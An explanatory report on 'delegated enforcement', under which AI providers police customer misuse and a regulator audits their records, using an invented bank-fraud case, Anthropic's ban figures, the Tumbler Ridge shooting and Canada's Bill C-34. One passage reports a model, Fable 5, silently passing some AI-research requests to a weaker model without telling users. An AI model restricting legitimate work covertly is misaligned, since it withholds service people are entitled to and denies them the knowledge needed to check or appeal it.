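# Delegated enforcement against AI misuse: providers police their users and a public regulator audits them

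## What delegated enforcement means and who would do what

Under delegated enforcement, private companies have a public duty to investigate and punish rule-breaking, and a government regulator checks how they do it. In artificial intelligence, these companies would be providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which run AI models and sell access to them. Each provider publishes a usage policy, its rules on what customers may do with its models. Providers would be legally required to look for misuse, meaning use that breaks the law or the usage policy, and to sanction the customers responsible with anything from a warning to a ban. They would also have to keep records of what they did, which the regulator would audit. The regulator could penalise a provider that did the work badly.

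Most parts of delegated enforcement already exist. Providers ban customers on their own initiative, and US regulators of securities and futures markets have relied on private enforcers for decades.

### One case from start to finish

In an invented example, a firm calling itself Halden Outreach opens an account with a provider in early March and pays by card. It connects through the provider's API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Halden describes itself as a marketing agency, but its actual business is bank fraud. Its software asks the model for thousands of polite, personalised messages posing as a bank's "security team", each telling the recipient to move their savings to a "safe" account that belongs to Halden.

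On 9 March the provider's filter, a program that scores traffic for signs of fraud, raises an alert. An analyst looks at three messages, mistakes them for a bank's customer-service templates and closes the alert in under two minutes. Closing an alert without a sanction is called a no-action decision. On 30 March the filter raises a second alert. A different analyst opens the full logs, sees messages written in the name of four banks, and finds two more accounts that pay with the same card. She writes up the evidence, her supervisor agrees, and the provider bans all three accounts that afternoon. Halden's owner appeals, saying he was writing examples to train bank staff to recognise scams. A reviewer who had no part in the ban asks him for a contract with any of the four banks, gets no answer, and upholds the ban.

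The provider's enforcement record contains both alerts, the log extracts, the names of the people who decided, the bans, the appeal and any report to the police. It also has to include the mistaken decision of 9 March, because a record of bans alone would show a regulator only the cases that the provider got right or thinks it got right.

The following January the regulator's examiners ask for a sample of the record, including closed alerts. They check whether the evidence supported the Halden ban and whether the appeal was genuine, without deciding the case again. Then they review what happened on 9 March. Say they find that managers expected analysts to clear an alert every two minutes, and that most fraud alerts in the sample ended the same way. Halden was then a missed case for three weeks, and the provider's staffing was at fault. The regulator can order the provider to change its staffing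 and fine it if it refuses. Had the owner's story been true, the examiners would have found the opposite error, a wrongful ban. If the provider had ignored Halden altogether, the regulator could have pursued the firm directly. The backstop power consists of this reserve authority and the power to penalise the provider.

### User, provider, regulator

Only Halden's owner knows from the start what the messages are for. As a user, he may do whatever the law and the usage policy allow, and he may appeal. He answers to the provider under a contract. He still answers to the criminal courts, because the provider can close his account but cannot jail him or return the victims' money.

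The provider sees the requests, the model's replies, the payment details and the links between accounts. It does not see what happens once the text leaves its servers, so the analyst who banned Halden did not know whether anyone had lost money. The provider may warn, restrict, suspend or ban users. Under delegated enforcement it would answer to the regulator for both missed cases and wrongful bans, which is the main change from present practice.

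The regulator knows what is in the enforcement record and what it gathers itself from victims, banks and the police. It may demand files, order changes and impose penalties, and it answers to the courts and the legislature. Its weakness is that it relies on the provider's own detection, so a fraud that never set off an alert leaves no entry in the record for it to sample.

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) replaced the usual two-party model of regulation, with a rule-maker and a rule-taker, with a general model of three parties, the regulator, the intermediary and the target. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to AI, but at a different point in the supply chain. Its intermediaries are compute providers, the companies that rent out data-centre computing power, and its targets are mostly AI developers. It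 proposes that compute providers secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify customers and, in some cases, enforce rules by cutting off access. As precedents it cites airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse boarding, and banks, which must do much the same with illicit money. Its definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell access to a ready-made model, the kind of service Halden bought.

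Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, extends the argument to API requests and finds that the principle transfers well but the practice does not. A company that trains a large model is a big, identifiable customer with a long-running job, whereas API traffic consists of many small requests, many of them generated by software, and the provider may know little about the customer beyond a card number. Ansari also notes that no version of the scheme covers models that anyone can download, because a fraudster can run one on his own machine, with no provider to police him.

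### Enforced self-regulation

The idea of auditing a private enforcer comes from the study of corporate crime. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, Braithwaite (1982) observed that governments would never be able to afford enough inspectors. He proposed that each company write its own rules, which an agency would approve or send back as too weak, and set up an independent compliance group to enforce them. Government inspectors would mainly protect that group's independence and "audit its efficiency and toughness", looking particularly at how many violators the company had disciplined. If managers overruled the group, its director would have to tell the agency or face criminal charges.

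Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, developed the proposal for enforced self-regulation and gave "enforced" two meanings: the state requires the firm to regulate itself, and the state can enforce the rules that the firm wrote. They treat the arrangement as subcontracting, in which a government can delegate rule-writing, monitoring or punishment separately, depending on the industry and its past conduct. For AI, a legislature could itself define fraud and leave only detection and sanctions to the provider, or it could go further and give approved usage policies the force of law. They placed the model between pure self-regulation and direct punishment, in a series of increasingly strict options that a state can threaten to use, and did not present it as the best option in most circumstances.

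But Braithwaite's companies policed their own plants and staff, whereas an AI provider would police its paying customers, so "self-regulation" describes the arrangement only loosely. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes a closer model, the "enforcer-firm". US agencies have made Facebook monitor the privacy safeguards of app developers and made banks monitor independent debt collectors and call centres. The firm must write inspection rights into its contracts and pressure or punish violators, and its main sanction is to stop doing business with them. Van Loo thought these arrangements too new and too little studied for a firm verdict.

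### Three neighbouring arrangements

Under purely voluntary policing, Halden's case could go the same way until January. After that, nobody would have the right to ask for the file, and nobody would learn about the two-minute target. The provider could also cut its fraud team in a bad quarter. Braithwaite objected to voluntary schemes because companies may be able to police themselves better than governments can without being more willing to do it. A voluntary programme stops violations that cost the company money and some that cost it nothing, but managers commonly ignore recommendations that go further. The provider had little financial reason to stop Halden, which paid its bills and whose victims had no connection to the provider.

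If the state policed misuse directly, officials would do the analysts' work themselves. They would need a very large staff and continuous access to the traffic of every customer, nearly all of them innocent. Direct inspection has had limited coverage in other industries. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate that the US government monitored only 1 or 2 percent of safety-related activities at nuclear plants in a year. Braithwaite compared inspection rates for brokers. Their own association inspected 45 percent of its members in 1968, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, inspected 5.5 percent of dealers outside the association in 1969. These figures are a poor guide to how much wrongdoing the inspectors found or punished. Braithwaite still wanted some direct inspection, for firms too small to run a compliance group and as a check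 on the large ones.

An industry body that polices the providers would check their conduct, such as whether they tested a model before release or published a safety plan, and would have no file on Halden. It could require its members to run a competent fraud team, and might audit that team on the state's behalf, but it would be an extra layer between provider and regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite call industry-wide self-regulation under government oversight "coregulation" and distinguish it from their own model, in which the state deals with each firm.

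### Which securities role a provider resembles

Much of the 2026 debate on AI oversight draws on a model from US finance, usually the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a public regulator. Its members are brokerage firms. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that these firms must join FINRA and that stock exchanges such as the New York Stock Exchange are also SROs.

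A provider is like an exchange that polices its traders, or a broker that watches its customers' accounts for money laundering, rather than like FINRA. All three sell access to something, see what their customers do with it, and can shut them out.

| Role | Securities markets | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People whose conduct is in question | Traders and brokers' customers | Users, such as Halden |
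| Business that gives them access and can withdraw it | Exchange or broker | Provider |
| Private body that polices those businesses | FINRA, for brokerage firms | None yet |
| Public regulator | SEC | The regulator that would audit enforcement records |

If Halden had laundered its takings through a brokerage account, the broker would have been required to detect it. If the broker missed it, FINRA would later have asked why. One important difference is that an exchange writes its rules under SEC supervision, while an AI provider can change its usage policy whenever it likes.

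Almost all the 2026 proposals belong in the third row of the table. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) concerns the safety of the models themselves. Thomas would have his body target catastrophic risks, and his example is a company that releases a model without the required biological-risk tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) likewise describes an organisation modelled on FINRA. Gadinis's *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) comes closer to delegated enforcement, since it proposes adding independent standards and audits to the companies' internal safety systems. Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute on what financial regulation can teach AI policy, would allow SROs only a narrow role. Creating a FINRA for AI would not by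 itself settle who investigates Halden. FINRA's successes and scandals are also only indirect evidence of whether providers would police their customers well, and the conduct of exchanges and brokers is a closer comparison.

### The case for and the case against

The argument for delegation is that the provider already has the logs, the expertise and the power to cut off access. It can connect three accounts through one payment card in an afternoon and close them within the hour, before a prosecutor could finish drafting a request for the data. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) advises lawmakers to identify the actor best placed to prevent a given harm, and for fraud through an API that is often the provider. Braithwaite found a similar advantage inside drug companies. At one Australian plant, the parent company's inspectors came unannounced twice a year, usually three of them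 for more than a week, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year, on a date the staff knew in advance. He was describing the more reputable companies, so the comparison somewhat overstates the quality of private inspection. Van Loo adds that a regulator can more easily oversee a few large firms it already regulates than a whole new class of private auditors.

The argument against delegated enforcement is that the provider's income comes from the people it polices. Van Loo compares auditors with enforcer-firms. An auditor is weak because it can lose a client by refusing to approve the client's report. An enforcer-firm is strong because it is usually a customer of the businesses it polices, or a partner they cannot do without. An AI provider has some of each position, since it can cut off access, but its users pay it and can try a competitor if they dislike strict treatment.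 The conflict probably matters little for Halden, whose fees are trivial compared with the embarrassment of a newspaper story. It matters a good deal for a customer with a contract worth millions, because an analyst may feel some pressure to close alerts about that customer. Braithwaite conceded that no rule can fully protect a compliance group from its own management, which can always cut its budget or make its staff miserable. Van Loo worries about accountability to the public, because courts rarely review this kind of enforcement and outsiders have little say in its rules.

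### Where the law stands

As of early December 2026, no country is known to have enacted the whole scheme. The evidence is most direct for the United States. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reported in September that no single federal law specifically targets companies developing highly capable AI, and that developers have no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour to the public. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) covers laws in three US states, California, New York and Illinois, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These duties concern a developer's own models rather than public audits of customer bans. California passed its law in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still treated how to implement it as an open choice in November.

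## How providers detect, investigate and sanction misuse today

No country has enacted the whole scheme, so each provider decides how to police its customers, and outsiders know the process mainly from what the companies choose to publish. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes more about enforcement than its main rivals, so much of the public information comes from one company.

### Rules and logs

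Enforcement starts from the usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to the company's products: people who use the Claude app, businesses that build on the API, customers who reach Claude through a cloud company or reseller, and end users of products with Claude inside. It would apply to Halden Outreach, the invented fraud firm, from the first day, and to a teenager who has probably never heard of Anthropic but is chatting to a shop's Claude-based help desk.

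*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms that five providers had in November 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek all prohibited illegal activity, harm to children, incitement to violence and abuse of the platform itself. Only Anthropic and OpenAI specifically prohibited developing weapons. Google's terms covered many subjects but had few specific clauses on each, and DeepSeek's were short and general. Davidson and colleagues worry mostly about legitimate researchers, who have to guess what vague terms allow. Vague terms would also make auditing harder, because an analyst could use a broad enough clause to justify either banning a customer or taking no action, and an auditor who disagreed would have no specific rule to cite.

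To check conduct against the policy, a provider can log each prompt and reply with the time and the account. Keeping logs longer helps investigators but gives users less privacy. In the Halden case, three weeks passed between the first alert and the second. If the provider had deleted its logs after fourteen days, it would still have caught the fraud on 30 March, but the analyst could not have reread the 9 March messages and seen that her colleague had misread them. Some business customers, typically those with confidential records, negotiate contracts under which the provider deletes prompts and replies almost at once. Filters can still score these messages as they pass through, but a reviewer who opens the case a week later will find little more than the score and the billing details.

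### Automated detection

Providers first use software to detect misuse. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), published under the EU's law on online platforms, describes the company's classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. The classifiers are Claude models with special instructions or extra training, and several can monitor one conversation at once, each for a different kind of harm. To detect images of child sexual abuse, the company also uses hash matching, in which software reduces each uploaded image to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. User reports supplement these tools.

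Hash matching finds only images that someone has already catalogued. Anthropic (2026) gives a rare breakdown by detection method. In the first half of 2026 the company sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for images not yet in any database produced 2,018. Fraud is harder to catalogue because Halden's software writes each message afresh, so for most kinds of misuse the classifier has to do nearly all the detection.

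Classifiers also miss misuse when they are not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models to give feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, and a sample of its alerts would not have revealed it.

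Even with full coverage, a good classifier will mostly flag innocent people if misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has one million accounts and 0.1 percent of them, or 1,000, misuse the model. Its classifier flags 90 percent of those 1,000 and, by mistake, 0.5 percent of the other 999,000. That makes 900 correct flags and 4,995 false ones, so only about 15 percent of flags point to actual misuse. In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that misuse the model, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

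share of flags that are correct = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A classifier that caught all 1,000 misusers would raise the share of correct flags only from 15 to 17 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of ten, to 0.05 percent, would raise it to 64 percent. In practice, a provider usually reduces false alarms by setting a stricter threshold for flagging, which makes it miss more real cases.

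The share of flags that are correct also depends on what the provider counts as misuse. If 5 percent of accounts broke the rules, about 90 percent of flags would be correct, and 5 percent may be closer to the true rate when every kind of rule-breaking is counted. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports an estimate from the company's stock-market filing that customers who violated its rules brought in 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The share of accounts may be very different, since a few heavy users could have brought in most of that revenue. Still, a flag for "broke some rule" is probably much more reliable than a flag for "is defrauding bank customers", because far fewer accounts are doing the latter.

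### Human review and linked accounts

If the provider in the first example banned every flagged account, it would ban 4,995 innocent customers to stop 900 guilty ones. Suppose instead that human reviewers check the flags, confirming 90 percent of the correct ones and wrongly confirming 5 percent of the false ones. The provider then makes 810 justified bans and about 250 wrongful ones, so about three quarters of its bans are right. It misses 190 misusers, including the 100 that the classifier never flagged. Spending twenty minutes on each of the 5,895 flags takes nearly 2,000 hours. Spending two minutes, the target for Halden's first analyst, takes under 200, which is why a manager might be tempted to set such a target.

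*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reproduces OpenAI's 2024 description of this division of labour. Classifiers found content that might break the rules, and reviewers checked that the classifiers were blocking the right things and studied how people used the models. OpenAI also investigated unusual API traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse.

Anthropic does not publish how many of its bans a person reviewed first. Judging by the volume, software probably decides most of them. The company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Spending five minutes on each would have required about 650 reviewers working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Spending five minutes on each appeal would have required about 23. For many users, then, the appeal may well be the first time a person looks at the case.

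Once an analyst confirms serious misuse, she looks for other accounts that the same people control, as with Halden's three accounts on one payment card. Investigations of organised groups use much more than billing data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, analysts found several clusters of accounts whose operators used different tools and appeared unrelated. After comparing the operators' methods and aims, the analysts concluded that they were all probably affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it unless paid. In another case, analysts linked an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations to a Russian group, partly because the evidence matched what others had published about the group.

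The ShinyHunters investigation also shows that the account holder can be a victim. During several break-ins, the attackers stole AI API keys, the passwords that a customer's software uses to connect to a model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The provider would have seen this traffic under a legitimate customer's name. The right response was to cancel the key and warn its owner, because banning the owner would have punished the wrong party.

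Identity checks give providers another way to connect a person with an account. The blogger ypyl (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* that from 8 July 2026 Anthropic would ask for photo identification and a selfie when it suspected abuse or underage use. Business and API customers were exempt, so for them the provider has to rely on the contract, the payment details and what they say about themselves.

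### Sanctions and notice

Between a warning and a ban, Anthropic can slow down a customer's requests, limit its access or suspend it, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. A provider can also act on a single conversation without sanctioning the account. *The Claude 'Ban'* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, describes a rule on abusive treatment of Claude, in force from 12 November 2026, whose main sanction is ending the chat.

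These lighter measures matter because of the base-rate problem. When 85 percent of flags are wrong, an innocent user loses a minute if the provider blocks one reply, but may lose months of work if it bans him. A sensible provider would respond to unconfirmed flags with mild, reversible measures and ban users only after a reviewer has checked the case. For a few harms, such as help with a biological weapon, it might reasonably suspend the user first and investigate afterwards. After a ban, the provider still has to decide whether to call the police. This was the issue in the case of the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, whose perpetrator OpenAI had already banned.

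The sharpest dispute over notifying users concerned one of the milder measures. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, then its most capable public model, with a 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that, according to the card, Fable 5 would pass some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model without telling the user. Researchers complained online within a day. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed instead that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could.

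On 10 June Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction but kept it in place. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to another model, Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason each time. The company defended the restriction by saying that its terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems with Claude, and that it did not want foreign adversaries to use the model to catch up with the United States in chips and software. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

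Anthropic's rules had arguably already allowed silent downgrades. ConductAtlas quotes a clause that lets the company "block or modify model outputs" when a request breaks the policy, and adds that undisclosed changes could conflict with US law on deceptive business practices. Anthropic said that the safeguard did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work, but customers who could not see a downgrade could not check this, report a mistake or appeal. Silent downgrades would also be the hardest sanction for an auditor to examine, because the only trace would be whatever the provider chose to log.

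Banned users at least learn that they have been banned. Anthropic says it can ban users for repeatedly violating its usage policy, opening an account from a country it does not serve, or breaching its terms of service. Banned users can still log in to fill out an appeal form, delete their account or, with some restrictions, download their data. The Safeguards team both enforces the policy and handles appeals. The fairness of an appeal depends partly on whether a different person reviews the case, which Anthropic does not disclose.

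### When the customer is a business

A chat app account usually belongs to one person, but an API account may serve thousands of people with whom the provider has no direct relationship. Suppose a language-tutoring app has 200,000 learners, and forty of them use it to write threatening messages. If the provider bans the app, it cuts off 199,960 people who did nothing wrong. To stop only the forty, it has to ask the app's owner to find them, because the owner holds the user accounts. The owner therefore becomes an enforcer too, one step further than the provider from any regulator.

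Anthropic warns individuals when it believes their prompts break the policy, but its warnings to API customers depend on how much violating traffic comes from the entire account. This threshold works well for a firm like Halden, whose traffic is nearly all fraudulent, but it is a crude measure for the tutoring app.

Complaints from the public also tend to stop at the business that deploys the model. Center for American Progress' *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) compared ChatGPT with My AI, a chatbot that Snapchat built on OpenAI's model. ChatGPT users could report harmful replies to OpenAI, but Snapchat users reported them to Snapchat, and OpenAI did not require its business customers to pass such reports on. The think tank reviewed six developers and found that only Microsoft vetted customers who wanted to modify its abuse monitoring.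 Microsoft asked applicants about their organisation and industry and accepted only seven narrow uses. The companies may have changed their practices since 2024.

When a cloud company resells a model, it and the developer may each have only part of the evidence that an investigator needs. A customer that uses Claude through a cloud company, for example, is subject to Anthropic's usage policy, but it pays the cloud company, which knows its name and billing history and can close its account. A law that created delegated enforcement would have to make one of the two companies the delegate, or make both responsible and require them to share files.

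A customer's complaint on the forum Hacker News in April 2026, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, shows how awkward it can be to sanction an organisation. Anthropic had suspended the firm's team subscription, and the firm did not know why. The customer wondered whether staff had set off a filter by asking about fertiliser or satellite positioning. The firm's separate API account still worked and was still billed, but its administrators could not open it because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. A day and a half after appealing, the firm had heard nothing. This is only the firm's side, and somebody there may have done something serious. But if the ban was justified, Anthropic had left the API open to a customer it did not trust, and if the ban was a mistake, Anthropic had locked out a whole business. Its help pages now describe a milder step for organisations, a hold for unusual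 activity with a button to request a review.

### Anthropic's enforcement figures

Anthropic is unusual in publishing totals, which it updates twice a year on its Transparency Hub. The table combines the updates from February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last three columns are calculated from the rounded totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per ban | Overturns per appeal | Overturns per ban |
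| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the last period, and Anthropic's update does not explain why. The definition did not visibly change between the last two rows. The first two updates mention only violations of the usage policy, but the January 2026 update had already added breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries. The identity checks came too late to explain much, since the company was only testing them on a small sample before July. Growth in the number of users, waves of automated sign-ups and more aggressive detection could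 all have contributed. Appeals might have lagged behind bans if most of the extra bans had hit fake accounts that software opened in bulk, but they grew about as fast. That is weak evidence, because whoever runs fake accounts can also file appeals for them.

The success rate of appeals rose from 3.3 to 10.6 percent, which could mean that Anthropic banned more innocent people or reviewed appeals more generously. Some of the June appeals were probably still waiting for an answer when the company counted.

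The last column is not an error rate, because 96.5 percent of bans drew no appeal. If every overturned ban was a real error, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026. If the users who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the number would be about 1.2 million. The real figure is probably well below that, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. However, some innocent users will have switched to another chatbot instead of appealing. The published numbers are compatible with anything in this range.

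The totals also don't separate API customers from chat users or give the reasons for bans. A student who signed up from an unsupported country and a fraud ring that robbed pensioners each count as one account. The table contains no information about missed cases, because a ban total can rise when misuse rises, detection improves or the provider becomes stricter. To estimate them, someone would have to examine a sample of the traffic that the filters passed.

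### What other providers disclose

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026 and counts of government requests for user data, but no total of banned accounts. Its enforcement against other misuse appears mainly in threat reports, which describe selected investigations. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) summarised the February report, in which OpenAI described banning romance scammers, people who ran covert propaganda and users with ties to the Chinese police. One of the propaganda efforts was a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Some of the criminals had posed as law firms or US officials.

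Threat reports are the best public evidence of what a thorough investigation looks like, but they are poor evidence of how well a provider enforces its rules in general. Anthropic writes that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A company also has no reason to include an investigation that went badly. The reports contain a lot about Russian espionage but nothing about what happens to an ordinary fraud alert like Halden's.

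In 2024 the Center for American Progress found that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic did not disclose how many violations of their usage rules they detected or received reports of. Anthropic began to publish ban totals a few months later.

The most systematic comparison is the index by Wan and colleagues, which gives 13 companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. Five points concern usage policies: who may use the model, what uses the policy allows or forbids, how the company enforces the policy, how often it does so, and how the rules vary by region. Anthropic scored all five, Google four, OpenAI three and Meta two. Microsoft declined to take part.

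Wan and colleagues do not break these scores down by company, but some of the detail follows from the totals. Every company earned the first two points, so Meta earned nothing for disclosing its enforcement methods or frequency. OpenAI earned only one of the remaining three points, so it must have missed at least one of those two, and Google must have earned at least one of them. The index measures only disclosure, and a company with a badly run enforcement team could score full marks. The 2025 edition also dropped earlier questions about whether companies justify their sanctions and allow appeals, which would matter a lot to a wrongly banned customer.

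The scores describe what companies disclosed in 2025, and companies can disclose less in later years because disclosure is voluntary. The average score across all 100 points fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, although many of the index's questions changed between the two years. Among the companies, OpenAI most clearly reduced what it disclosed about enforcement. In 2024 it gave a detailed account of its classifiers, reviewers and escalating sanctions. Wan and colleagues contrast that account with the system card for o3, a 2025 model. In the passage they quote, OpenAI explains only that the model can refuse to use the image generator if a prompt may violate the company's policies.

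## When a provider must tell the authorities

A banned customer keeps his plans and whatever the model has already told him, and he can sign up again under another name within minutes. This hardly matters if he is a spammer. But if he is thinking about killing people, banning him without calling the police leaves him as dangerous as before, and the one company that knew about the danger loses track of him.

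In the United States and Canada, the provider decides whether to report a threat to the authorities. Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that the US Stored Communications Act generally stops providers from giving customers' messages to the government, but makes an exception when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Canadian privacy law has a similar exception, and neither law requires a report. A legal duty to report would remove the provider's choice in the cases it covered. Under delegated enforcement, the regulator could also examine cases in which a provider reviewed a threat and did not report it.

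### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's misuse-detection systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a young woman from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Her posts included scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed them, according to Van Dort's summary of press reports, and the company banned the account. It did not tell the police because it judged that the posts did not meet its standard for doing so, an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

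She got round the ban by opening a second account. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then six people at the local secondary school, then herself. Five of the eight victims were students. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. It had not found the second account until after the attack, Global News reported. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the ban to the public on 20 February.

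Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa four days later and complained that it had brought no substantial new safety measures. That week the company wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, that it had already loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police. It said that mental-health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases, and it accepted that a user might pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. It also said that it would have referred the June 2025 account to the police under the new protocol.

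OpenAI said it had made the change "several months ago" but did not say when. If that was before 10 February, then for some time the company had both the file on the banned account and a rule under which it would have reported the account, and apparently nobody checked the file against the rule. Solomon saw the same problem and asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to reassess every message the company had flagged in the past year, Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Solomon said afterwards that OpenAI would do it. The company's spokesperson confirmed the stronger criteria but not the reassessment, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

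British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, and that the company's leaders refused. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, quotes the filing's claim that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". No court has tested these allegations. The claim about the telephone call is hard to prove because it depends on what officers would have found, and what the law would have let them do, eight months before the attack. The allegation about the reviewers matters more for delegated enforcement, because Braithwaite's rule for overruled compliance directors would have sent such a dispute to the government.

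The province's first claim relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a particular woman, and later killed her. The court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company. The analogy is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient and *Tarasoff* involved an identifiable victim. Even if the province wins, the ruling will come years after the event, establish a duty only in California, and give few details about when providers must make a report and to whom.

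### What Canada's bill would do

The Canadian government introduced a broad online-safety bill, *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), in June 2026. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and give the operators of large chatbots a duty to act responsibly. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

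The bill relies on guidelines and disclosure to govern police reports. The Commission would have to publish guidelines on when an operator should notify the RCMP. The trigger would be content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will cause death or serious bodily harm. This test does not mention imminence, so it is broader than the one OpenAI applied in June 2025. Operators would also have to tell the Commission how many notifications they made, to which forces, and what criteria they use "if any", so a company with no criteria could comply by saying it has none.

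The bill also requires operators to keep the records that show whether they are complying with their duties. But a guideline about what an operator "should" do is a weak basis for a duty, so the records probably would not have to include decisions *not* to call the police. Those are the decisions an auditor would most want to see after Tumbler Ridge. The maximum penalty is 3 percent of global revenue or 10 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026).

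As of 5 December 2026, the bill was still in committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that one day of public testimony remained and that amendments would follow in the new year. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes an opposition MP who cited the government's estimate that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to get going. On that estimate, the guidelines would probably not appear before 2028.

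British Columbia wants the federal government to go further and change the Criminal Code. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) quotes law professor Robert Diab, who thinks existing offences and the bill together would be enough. Prime Minister Mark Carney said only that Parliament would address AI safety in the current session.

### The argument over a legal duty

Each company sets its own threshold for telling the authorities about a user, and most of the public did not know OpenAI's until after eight people had died. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, argues that a clear legal threshold would also protect companies, because they could answer privacy complaints by saying they had followed the law. Van Dort adds that a duty to report would take a hard judgment away from people with a commercial interest in the outcome. She proposes that providers report serious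 threats to a tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to involve the police.

Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks the police should hear about a real concern for people's safety even when the threat is not imminent. But she says a rule that sends them every suspicion is "just not workable", because they could not process the reports and many would concern harmless behaviour. Canada considered a reporting requirement in 2021 and dropped it after a backlash. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), she predicts that a legal baseline would probably differ little from the policy OpenAI already had. If she is right, a hasty law could have required every provider to make the same decision OpenAI made in June 2025.

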